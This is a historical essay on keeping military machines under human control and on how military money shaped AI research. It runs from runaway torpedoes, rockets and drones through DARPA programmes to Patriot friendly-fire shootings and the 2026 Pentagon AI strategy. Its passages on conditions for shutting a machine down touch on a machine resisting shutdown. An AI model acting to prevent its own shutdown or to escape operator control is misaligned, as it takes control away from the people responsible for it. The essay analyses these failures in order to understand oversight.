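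A machine's price affects whether people are willing to order its destruction. Nobody would have hesitated to lose a machine as cheap as the Bug, but modern drones cost far more. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that prepares its combat units, reported that a Reaper worth $9.9 million was intentionally crashed in November 2015 after a generator failure and an error at the control station. The command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) puts the loss of another Reaper, in Africa in 2023, at $21.5 million. The Air Force has still given up aircraft when it had to, but these costs give it a reason to try everything else first.

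### When control failed

The American submarine Tang sank on 24 October 1944 after one of its own torpedoes hit it. The U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, draws on the accounts of the nine survivors. The Tang fired its last two torpedoes to finish off a damaged Japanese transport. The crew had spent about an hour checking both and found that the steering moved freely. One ran straight, but the other turned sharply left as soon as it left the tube and circled tightly back. The men on the bridge could see its glowing wake. The submarine went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after firing.

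The torpedo had a built-in safety device. The flow of water turned a small propeller, which armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. At 29 knots, a torpedo covers about 330 yards in 20 seconds, so this one had time to arm before it came back. The crew noticed the fault almost at once but could not send the torpedo an order because it had no receiver. The Hague rule would not have helped either, since it concerns torpedoes that have already missed.

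The Navy had evidence that another submarine, the Tullibee, had sunk the same way in March 1944, and was developing a device to prevent circular runs. German submarine commanders had instructions to dive deep after firing an acoustic torpedo, in case it returned.

### The rocket that landed in Mexico

On 29 May 1947, a modified V-2 launched from White Sands flew south instead of north. It crossed the border and landed just outside Ciudad Juárez, narrowly missing a store of mining explosives and injuring nobody.

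Accounts agree that the guidance failed, but they differ on why the cut-off did not keep the rocket on the range. The White Sands Missile Range Museum thinks that the rocket changed course when its motor had nearly burned out, so the cut-off signal had little or no effect. At the time, the commanding officer, Lieutenant Colonel Harold Turner, blamed an error of judgment by the safety staff, who he said had not shut off the motor as soon as they saw the rocket swerve. 2nd Life Media Alamogordo's *Alamogordo, White Sands and The Missiles that Blew Up* reproduces the *El Paso Times* report of his explanation.

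Ernst Steinhoff, a German rocket engineer who worked on the launches, later said he had made that choice deliberately. In an interview held by the University of Alabama in Huntsville (1971), he recalled that control failed after 15 or 20 seconds and that he let the fuel burn to spare a city block. In This Day in Aviation's more dramatic version, a scientist physically held back the safety officer, but neither Turner nor Steinhoff mentioned a struggle.

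Turner's and Steinhoff's accounts are consistent, because both imply that someone could have cut the fuel earlier and did not. Turner's is hard to dismiss because he gave it within a day and was criticising his own staff. Steinhoff gave his 24 years later, and it makes him look good. On any of these accounts, the second condition failed because no order took effect in time to make a difference.

If Steinhoff was right, the safest choice may have been to let the rocket run, because a rocket that loses power falls on whatever is below it. The operators in November 1946 had also waited for their rocket to pass the camp.

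The Army suspended launches until it could show better control. Time magazine described the system that Herbert Karsch, the flight safety officer, set up. Two observers followed each rocket through telescopes, one watching for drift to the east or west and the other for drift to the north or south. Each telescope had a screen in front of it marked with curved lines, and a rocket that crossed a line was probably heading out of bounds. Karsch could then send a signal to cut the fuel, or another to blow off the nose so that the rocket might fall nearby at low speed. He later acquired a computer that took readings from two telescopes and predicted where the rocket would land, which gave him more time to decide.

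### Two runaways in 1956

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an unmanned Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, from Point Mugu on the California coast. It should have stayed over the ocean, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*, it stopped responding to commands and turned towards Los Angeles. Experts thought that either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver on the aircraft had failed.

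Two Air Force jets took off to shoot down the drone. They had rocket pods and no cannon, according to The X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, and the rockets were unguided. The crews fired 208 rockets, and all of them missed. The rockets started brush fires, and fragments went through the front window of a house in Palmdale and hit a moving car. The drone ran out of fuel, cut through some power lines and crashed in the desert. The X-Hunters found the wreckage in 1997. One of them was Peter Merlin, who wrote *Crash Course* and was a NASA archivist at the time of the find.

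The order never took effect, and the attempt to shoot the Hellcat down did more damage than the aircraft itself did. The Hellcat flew until it ran out of fuel.

Less than four months later, on 5 December 1956, the US Air Force lost a Snark, a jet-powered cruise missile built to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Snark tests had already gone badly, and Brookings notes that so many missiles crashed around Cape Canaveral that people called the sea there "Snark infested". *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by a former contractor on the missile range, describes the loss.

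The missile took off from Florida to fly to the Puerto Rico area and back. It began to drift eight miles to the right in every hundred, then stopped responding to steering commands. The safety officer on Mayaguana, in the Bahamas, sent the destruct signal, but nothing happened. Stations farther along the route tried too. Staff at the last one, on St Lucia, later told a visitor that four of them had marched round the safety console, each stopping to try the destruct switch. Fighters from Puerto Rico took off too late to catch the missile, which was last seen off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon.

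The Air Force's investigation found that the voltage in the missile had dropped too low for the destruct system to switch to its emergency battery, since the switch itself needed power from the main supply. The people on the ground had noticed the problem early and had plenty of time to act, but a fault in the missile had disabled the means of destroying it. The Air Force fitted later Snarks with a second power line.

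Nobody knows for certain where the missile came down. One report placed it in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, about 2,800 miles from Cape Canaveral, but the magazine estimates that it had fuel for only about 2,450 miles.

### The drone helicopter that the Navy kept losing

DASH, the Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter, was a US Navy aircraft of the 1960s that could carry torpedoes or nuclear depth charges. Unlike most earlier armed drones, it was supposed to drop its weapon and return to the ship, but many of the drones did not return. McKinnon reports hundreds of crashes and blames old control equipment and crews with little training, whose average age was 18½. The manufacturer had lost 3 of 543 drones in initial flight tests, but the Navy did not keep up the same checks and maintenance.

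According to Wikipedia's *Gyrodyne QH-50 DASH*, more than half of the 746 DASH drones were lost at sea. It attributes over 80% of operational losses to single failures in the electronics. The Navy considered DASH expendable, so the designers used ordinary industrial parts and no backups. Congress's auditors reviewed the programme in GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters* (1970). According to the report's full title, the Navy started production before it finished development and testing.

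The second condition failed in many of these crashes because a single broken part could cut the operator off. The fourth became a problem as the losses mounted, since a drone cheap enough to lose once may be too expensive to lose hundreds of times. Operators also got black marks on their records when a drone went down, even though the Navy had designed the drones to be expendable. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara withdrew the funding in 1966, although some ships carried the drones for years afterwards.

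Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson defended DASH in a 1970 letter, reproduced in Gyrodyne Helicopters' *How The Navy Failed DASH*, by pointing out that the United States had lost 4,060 manned helicopters in Vietnam. That total is weak evidence about reliability without the number of flights, and many of those helicopters were in combat. The comparison is still relevant to how many losses are acceptable, because losing a drone does not kill a crew.

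### Drones that lost contact in 2009

Stored instructions to fly home are little use if a drone can no longer fly. Two American Predator drones supporting the war in Afghanistan failed to return after losing contact in spring 2009. One was carrying a Hellfire missile when it lost contact on 20 April and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The other disappeared on 13 May. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) presumes that it crashed, but nobody had found it.

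On 13 September a larger drone, a Reaper on a combat mission, kept flying after its operators lost control. Harwood explains in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that losing "positive control" means the operators could no longer connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* confirms that the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace and that a manned Air Force aircraft took action to bring it down. The drone hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

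Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more details, summarising a *New York Times* report on leaked Pentagon documents. The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. After an F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile, the operator regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into the mountain. The second condition had failed for most of the incident, but the backup worked because a fighter with a guided missile was close enough to use it, which had not been true over Palmdale.

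### Whether simple machines can be subordinate

A torpedo cannot decide to disobey, so a sceptic could argue that calling it "subordinate" makes no more sense than calling a stone subordinate to its thrower. On this view, the accidents were breakdowns, like a burst boiler, and are not evidence about command.

A machine can usefully be called subordinate even if it has no mind. It is subordinate if what it does next depends on what the people in charge of it want now, even if they have changed their minds since launch. The V-2 of November 1946 was subordinate while its motor was burning, because its operators could still bring it down. The Snark stopped being subordinate partway through its flight. The Tang's torpedo, though not at all clever, was not subordinate from the moment it left the tube.

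Diplomats were already using a similar idea in 1907, when they required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control" them. They applied the idea of control even to contact mines, which are very simple weapons.

Merlin writes that Air Force leaders chose the name "remotely piloted aircraft" in 2010, partly to persuade aviation regulators that such aircraft are always under positive control. A few months earlier, the Air Force had lost positive control of a Reaper and sent a fighter after it.

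The sceptic is right that the machines' simplicity did much to limit these accidents. When the signals failed, the Hellcat flew until its fuel ran out, and the Snark presumably did the same. Neither could refuel, repair itself or make another copy. None of these accidents tested the third condition, because the machines disobeyed through a fault or the lack of a link, and none acted to prevent its own shutdown. Shutdown explains why people kept control of some of the V-2s at White Sands, but limited endurance better explains why the machines that nobody could stop did not stay out of control.

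## How far military money drove artificial intelligence research

The Snark and the runaway Hellcat could hold a course and do little else. A machine that could recognise a tank, plan a route or understand an order needed a different kind of research, and for decades the American armed forces were its biggest patron. A patron like that can drive research in at least four ways:

1. It pays for the work.
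2. It decides which problems researchers try to solve.
3. It buys the results before they are good or cheap enough for anyone else.
4. Its fear of a rival creates urgency, so that people act sooner or spend more than they otherwise would.

Military funding and the pursuit of advantage over a rival can each occur without the other. An air force may pay a mathematician for years without caring what the mathematician works on, and a rival's success may alarm a company that has never had a military contract.

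### Gun-aiming, computers and the first AI programs

In the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners had to aim ahead of their targets. If a bomber flew at 100 metres a second and the shell took 15 seconds to reach its height, the gunner had to aim 1,500 metres ahead, and the pilot might turn in the meantime. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict an aircraft's position statistically from its recent path. The device never went into service, but the work interested Wiener in feedback, in which a machine uses its own errors to correct its next action. Whitehead's torpedoes had used feedback decades earlier, and Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* treated it as a principle common to animals and machines.

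War supplied the problem, the money and the urgency for cybernetics, but the link to AI is looser. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes cybernetics as part of the mixture from which AI emerged, along with early work on networks of simulated neurons. The computers that AI needed had a more direct military origin. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1943 for its ballistics laboratory.

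According to Haigh, military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s. That figure covers every field of research and excludes private spending, so it does not mean that the military paid for 80% of AI research. The armed forces were also the computer industry's most important early customer. In that decade, IBM earned more from custom military systems than from its new standard computers, and almost all buyers of its first commercial model, the 701, were government agencies or defence contractors.

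AI itself began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. The mathematician John McCarthy organised it with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Companies paid for their own staff to attend.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program. It proved theorems from a famous textbook of mathematical logic. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up, and the programmers used an Air Force-funded computer. But Newell and Simon chose the problem, and proofs in symbolic logic had no obvious use to an air force.

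### ARPA and the first laboratories

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. Until then AI had consisted of a few small projects. ARPA turned the groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University into large laboratories. By one account that Haigh repeats, it spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Project MAC, its computing project at MIT, devoted about a third of a $2.3 million annual budget to AI, with few specific objectives. Newell later wrote that nothing like this support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

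Licklider justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better military command systems, but the laboratories heard much less about this argument. ARPA gave money to people it knew, without formal competition or asking for particular results. Licklider moved from ARPA back to MIT to run Project MAC, then returned to ARPA for a second term.

A robot called Shakey shows how far the work could drift from its military purpose. In 1966 ARPA's long-term goal was a machine that could gather and transmit information on a battlefield. The Stanford Research Institute built a wobbling cabinet on wheels that moved between rooms, switched lights on and off and pushed boxes. To plan Shakey's routes, the researchers invented a method called A*. At each step, it looks at the possible next points and explores the one with the lowest value of:

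*f = g + h*

Here *g* is the distance travelled to reach the point and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. A route that starts well but leads away from the goal soon gets a high score, so the program switches to a better one. As long as *h* never overestimates, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. A* has since been useful in many fields, though Shakey was never used on a battlefield.

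Congress became less tolerant of this freedom during the Vietnam War. In 1969 an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield limited the Pentagon to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Roland and Shiman (2002) note in *Strategic Computing* that Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Haigh dates the decisive restriction on ARPA to 1973. Managers began to describe their work differently. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, recalled writing AI submissions to Congress so that "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations".

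George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked every project for milestones and a measure of success, and he complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". At the start of the decade, DARPA's computing office had spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied work. Under Heilmeier, those shares roughly swapped. He also made deep cuts to DARPA's speech recognition research, which had been receiving $3 million a year. The best system, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, had come close to the target of understanding 1,000 words and may have beaten it, but nobody had agreed in advance exactly how to test whether a system met the target.

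Membership of the main American professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, which suggests that military money was not all that kept the field going. Haigh uses these figures to argue that the supposed "AI winter" of the 1970s mostly affected a few elite laboratories. But joining a professional group costs much less than running a laboratory, so the figures show that interest was spreading but are weak evidence of how much research people could afford to do.

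### A billion dollars for intelligent machines

DARPA's most ambitious attempt to direct AI, the Strategic Computing programme, began in 1983. Robert Kahn, who by then ran the agency's computing office, believed that microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that together they could produce intelligent machines. The programme cost $1,000,417,775.68 over the next decade, according to DARPA's accounts. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of it but withdrew its support before they had finished, so they had better access than most outsiders but no reason to flatter the agency.

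In his first proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the budget by citing competition with Japan. The Japanese government had recently unveiled its Fifth Generation project, an economically motivated plan to build powerful computers for AI. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate, to overcome its language barrier with the West. He came to believe the project was no great threat to the United States but would help him get money from Congress. By May 1983 Kahn had rewritten the proposal to make the Soviet Union the rival instead of Japan. Roland and Shiman judge that many members of Congress still found Japan's computers more alarming.

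Fear of Japan also led companies that wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon to fund research together. In 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered industry leaders to plan a joint research company. It opened the next year with 19 members and invested $300 million over eight years. Many of the founding companies had worried about the red tape that came with government money.

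Cooper insisted on promising Congress specific military machines from Strategic Computing. Kahn objected that this was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark, before they left, to describe what they would find. Cooper won, and the plan sent to Congress featured three applications, one for each of the main services.

The Army's application was an autonomous land vehicle that would scout ahead of troops. DARPA wanted it to travel more than 30 miles in one trip, at almost 40 miles an hour, while planning its own route and avoiding obstacles. According to the Good Science Project's detailed account of the three applications, the vehicle would need a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Comparable machines of the time could carry out 30 or 40 million.

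The aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract and had a vehicle following a road by May 1985. Software found the edges of the road in each camera image, calculated the centre line and steered along it. When an image looked unreliable, the vehicle followed a path worked out from earlier images. It covered about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. Within two years it reached 20 kilometres an hour on a longer track, but a change in the light or a shadow across the road could still cause errors. In August 1987 it crossed open country by itself for the first time. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) report in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that it reached 5 kilometres an hour in these trials and completed about three-quarters of them.

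The vehicle passed its public demonstrations partly because the engineers spent nearly all their time preparing for them. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that the project matched the Army's long-range plans, but the Army had not asked for a robot scout and would not help pay for one. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

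A cheaper project advanced the technology more. DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon $1.2 million for two test vehicles called NavLabs, with no strict timetable of demonstrations. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, used about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads to train a small neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, to steer. In 1995 a NavLab with a later system by Pomerleau drove itself for 98% of a trip from Washington to San Diego.

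The Air Force's application, the Pilot's Associate, was to be a crew member made of software. It would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and respond to simple spoken commands from the pilot. Its designers combined five expert systems, programs that apply "if this, then that" rules taken from human specialists. The contractors Lockheed and McDonnell agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped to win a much larger contract for a new fighter.

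In March 1988 Lockheed's version of the Pilot's Associate diagnosed a stuck fuel valve and advised a simulated pilot on how to evade an attack. It took 180 minutes to do the calculations for 30 minutes of flight. The designers expected faster computers to fix that, but other faults were harder to fix. The five systems worked toward separate goals and gave the pilot conflicting advice until Lockheed's engineers gave them a shared model of what the pilot was trying to do. The software also could not reliably recognise an aircraft's manoeuvre and predict where it would lead. The Air Force never put it into service.

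Battle management, the Navy's application, was meant to help commanders track ships and plan operations, and it worked. The developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor that received the same data as the headquarters. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes instead of 15 hours. Many of the Carnegie Mellon researchers working on a related system for aircraft carriers had no security clearance, so they developed it with invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year.

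Support for Strategic Computing faded for several reasons. A federal deficit-reduction law brought cuts in 1986 and 1987, which fell harder on DARPA because President Reagan protected his missile defence programme. A succession of managers each had a new plan for fitting the parts together. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, doubted that expert systems would ever do what the applications needed. DARPA gradually moved its effort to fast computers for scientific calculation and let Strategic Computing end in June 1993 without an announcement.

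Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed to produce machine intelligence but paid for useful parts of it. Speech recognition met its original targets. A program for planning military transport helped so much in the 1991 Gulf War that some people credit it with repaying everything the programme had spent on AI. The evidence that the military drove AI is mixed. DARPA funded the research, and Congress allowed it to because of rivalry with Japan and the Soviet Union. But DARPA promised specific weapons largely to sell the research, and only the Navy became a satisfied early customer.

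### The races in the desert

Fifteen years after cancelling its land vehicle, DARPA tried again by offering a prize. Any team could enter a car in a race across the desert, provided nobody drove it or steered it remotely. The first race, in March 2004, offered $1 million and drew applications from 106 teams. None of the 15 finalists got farther than nine miles along the 142-mile course.

The second race, in October 2005, had a 132-mile course and a $2 million prize. Stanford's car, Stanley, won. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, says in the article by Brachman, Gunning and Burke that five cars finished, but other passages give four and six. One of the five exceeded the ten-hour limit, which may explain the lower number. Stanley's lasers identified safe ground just ahead, and its software learned what that ground looked like on camera so that it could recognise similar ground farther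 away. In 2007 six teams completed a third contest, which added traffic and city streets.

DARPA's main contribution to the desert races was setting the problem. It paid a prize only for success, and university teams and their sponsors did most of the work. DARPA has since used similar contests for software that finds and repairs security flaws. The races also led from a military problem to a commercial product. Google's co-founder Larry Page watched the 2005 race and later persuaded Thrun to start the company's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of its early staff had taken part in DARPA's contests.

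### Commercial money takes over

The government's share of American computing had been falling long before Google existed. Roland and Shiman give these figures, which cover civilian as well as military agencies and all of computing, not only AI:

| Date | Federal share of spending on computer research | Federal share of computers in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | about two-thirds | more than half |
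| 1960 | no figure given | 20% |
| 1965 | half | 10% |
| 1975 | a quarter | 5% |
| 1979 | 15% | no figure given |

Most of the change came from growth in the computer industry. But companies did different research and usually wanted products within a few years, so a small federal share could still matter for work that would take longer to produce results.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made the shift much more obvious. The Navy had funded one of the earliest neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the 1950s, and DARPA had funded Pomerleau's road-follower. But the advances that led to today's language models depended on graphics chips that companies developed for video games, huge collections of text and pictures from the internet, and the research budgets of firms such as Google, whose researchers in 2017 published the design behind most language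 models. Bowne (2023) writes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that industry provides most of the funding for AI, and does so for civilian uses, whereas governments paid for earlier military technologies. The Pentagon now has to persuade AI companies to sell to it.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepts this description. In the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". He ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

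Hegseth set up seven projects. One tests new ways of fighting with swarms. Another develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to help plan and run battles. Others are meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" and to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to run commercial language models such as Grok on both secret and ordinary military networks.

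The armed forces can still influence what companies build. Hegseth wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which would stop suppliers from forbidding particular military uses. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what people intend. This is strong evidence that rivalry makes the Pentagon adopt AI faster, but weaker evidence that it makes companies invent AI faster, because they were already moving so quickly that the Pentagon had to hurry to keep up.

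### What the 2026 figures include

Hegseth's strategy puts private capital investment in American AI at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Several of the Pentagon's requests for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, look similar in size, but they cover very different things:

- The roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would pay for drones, training for their operators, a supply network to keep them working and defences against enemy drones, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).
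- Another $58.5 billion is for AI together with joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders, sensors and weapons. MeriTalk reports that $46 billion of this is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that would take several years to build.
- The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* has a broader heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", with $102.5 billion.

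Adding these figures would count some of the money twice. The $102.5 billion is part of a one-time request outside the regular defence budget, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that most of the drone money depends on the same kind of funding. Congress would have to approve this funding through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular budget, but that sum also covers missile defence and other programmes.

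The drone request is the least comparable with private investment in AI, because a drone can be a simple remote-controlled aircraft. Officials also told DefenseScoop (2026) that the roughly $70 billion they wanted for drones and counter-drone work across the Pentagon was "all going into existing systems and technologies".

The $58.5 billion is a closer match. Even if "hundreds of billions" meant only $200 billion, private investment would be more than three times as large, and the Pentagon would spread much of its money over several years. Still, $46 billion is 46 times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, before adjusting for inflation. If Congress approves the money, the armed forces could again become one of the most important buyers of AI, although companies would remain its main investors.

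### AI without military funding

Historians disagree about how Cold War military funding affected AI research. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that ARPA made AI part of an attempt to protect the United States inside a bubble of advanced technology, and that the military's interest in command and control shaped Licklider's ideas. Yarden Katz argues that AI has served militarism and capitalism throughout its history, even as its techniques changed. Haigh describes both views but prefers to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of a vast military budget to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

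Haigh's view fits the 1960s well, when researchers could take money for battlefield robots and build Shakey, but less well after Heilmeier began to demand military results. Edwards and Katz are right that researchers are poor judges of their own independence, since people who take money rarely say it changed what they did. But Roberts's recollection shows that the purposes officials gave Congress are not a reliable guide to what happened in the laboratory either.

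It is harder to say what would have happened without military money. Work on AI began without it: Shannon was writing about chess-playing computers at Bell Laboratories in 1950, and a private foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop. But the large university laboratories probably depended on military funding. IBM, the most likely alternative funder, lost interest, and an internal report there in about 1960 opposed broad support for AI. The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American science, made few grants for computing research in those years. Without ARPA, AI research in the 1960s might have consisted of small, scattered projects, with far fewer students and much less access to computers.

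Civilian funders could be less patient than military ones. Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds to stop funding the country's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. British support for AI research collapsed after his report appeared in 1973. American laboratories also faced harder questions in those years, but DARPA kept funding them.

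Without military money, speech recognition would probably have arrived later. Bell Laboratories was working on it in the 1950s, and IBM continued when DARPA stopped funding it. But James and Janet Baker, who founded the speech company Dragon Systems, developed their statistical method as students in DARPA's programme at Carnegie Mellon, then went to IBM, one of very few places where they could continue. Dragon released a successful dictation program in 1997, after more DARPA contracts.

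Thrun makes the stronger claim that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. He won its race and built a career on the result, so he knows the history well but has reason to be grateful. In Europe, however, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns developed cars that drove themselves on motorways in the 1980s and 1990s, with support from Daimler-Benz and a civilian European research programme. His work was not entirely civilian, because his university was run by the German armed forces. DARPA's races probably brought forward commercial investment by some years, and they certainly determined who led Google's project.

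The military may have contributed most to language models through its spending outside AI research. Military and aerospace orders gave Silicon Valley's chip industry its start, and the internet, which supplied much of the text the models learn from, grew out of ARPA's computer network. Other buyers and other networks might have appeared in time. But a history that counts only the grants to AI laboratories would miss both contributions, and a company training a language model today depends on chips and the internet far more than on anything that came out of Strategic Computing.

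## From the off switch to human supervision of fast weapons

Two of the four conditions for stopping a machine are that someone has time to use the off switch and that the signal gets through. War makes both harder to meet. A missile skimming over the sea can hit a ship within seconds of appearing on a gun's radar, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone. In these situations, a weapon that needs human permission to fire may lose to one that can fire without it.

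Armed forces have responded by making more of the decision in advance. A commander decides when, where and against what a weapon may fire, and the weapon then acts within those limits. Under **human supervision**, a person watches the weapon as it acts by itself and can stop it. This counts as control only if the person can understand what is happening and act before the weapon does.

### A ship's gun with seconds to fire

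The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. It has six rotating barrels and can fire 75 rounds a second.

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. If the radar is *h₁* metres above the water and the missile *h₂* metres, that happens at a distance in kilometres of roughly:

*4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)*

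A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one three times as fast takes about 30. The ship's longer-range weapons engage the missile for most of this time, and the Phalanx fires at any they miss.

Suppose the gun's own radar picks up the slower missile 5 kilometres away, and the gun can hit it reliably from about 1.5 kilometres:

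| Stage | Time to impact | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | no limit | Choose manual or automatic mode |
| The search radar detects the missile | 17 seconds | Order the gun to hold fire |
| The computer checks the missile's speed and whether it is heading for the ship, and a second radar tracks it | 17 to 5 seconds | Order the gun to hold fire |
| The gun fires, and the radar follows both bullets and missile to correct the aim | the last 5 seconds | Stop the gun |

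In manual mode the gun fires only when someone presses the fire button, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. Against the faster missile, the whole sequence takes less than six seconds, and the gun has under two seconds to hit it. A person can hardly do more in that time than press a button they were already planning to press, so the choice of mode is the most important human decision.

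Either mode can go wrong. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. In February 1991 the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

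### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from much farther away. Its crew sit in a van in front of radar screens, and an engagement goes roughly like this:

1. The radar finds an object and measures its height, speed and course.
2. The computer compares these with stored profiles and labels the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
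3. The system sends a coded radio question, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically.
4. The computer ranks the threats and recommends which to engage.
5. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to approve the shot. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the crew intervene.

A ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres a second from 75 kilometres away would arrive in 50 seconds, and the Patriot's interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. The Patriot's crew have more time than a Phalanx operator, but they cannot see the object, so they depend on the computer to identify it.

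In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the aircraft had not responded to the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

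The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed several things. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check what they saw against information from other units. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board also faulted the crew's training, which had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system. It thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

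A day or two later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that the order before this shooting was only to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

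The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the identification system had worked poorly and that Patriots were not well connected to the rest of the air defences. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. Patriots had to engage only a handful of Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to affect one of them. The board wanted operators more involved.

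A person approved the shot at the Tornado. The crew had the authority to stop the engagement but little information suggesting they should.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Speed is less of a problem for small attack drones, which often fly for many minutes before they strike. Their weakness is the radio link. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that most unmanned systems become "scrap" when jamming, terrain or distance cuts them off from their operator.

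Jamming works best exactly where the pilot most needs the link. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equal power and similar aerials, the jamming at the drone is stronger than the pilot's signal by a factor of:

*(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²*

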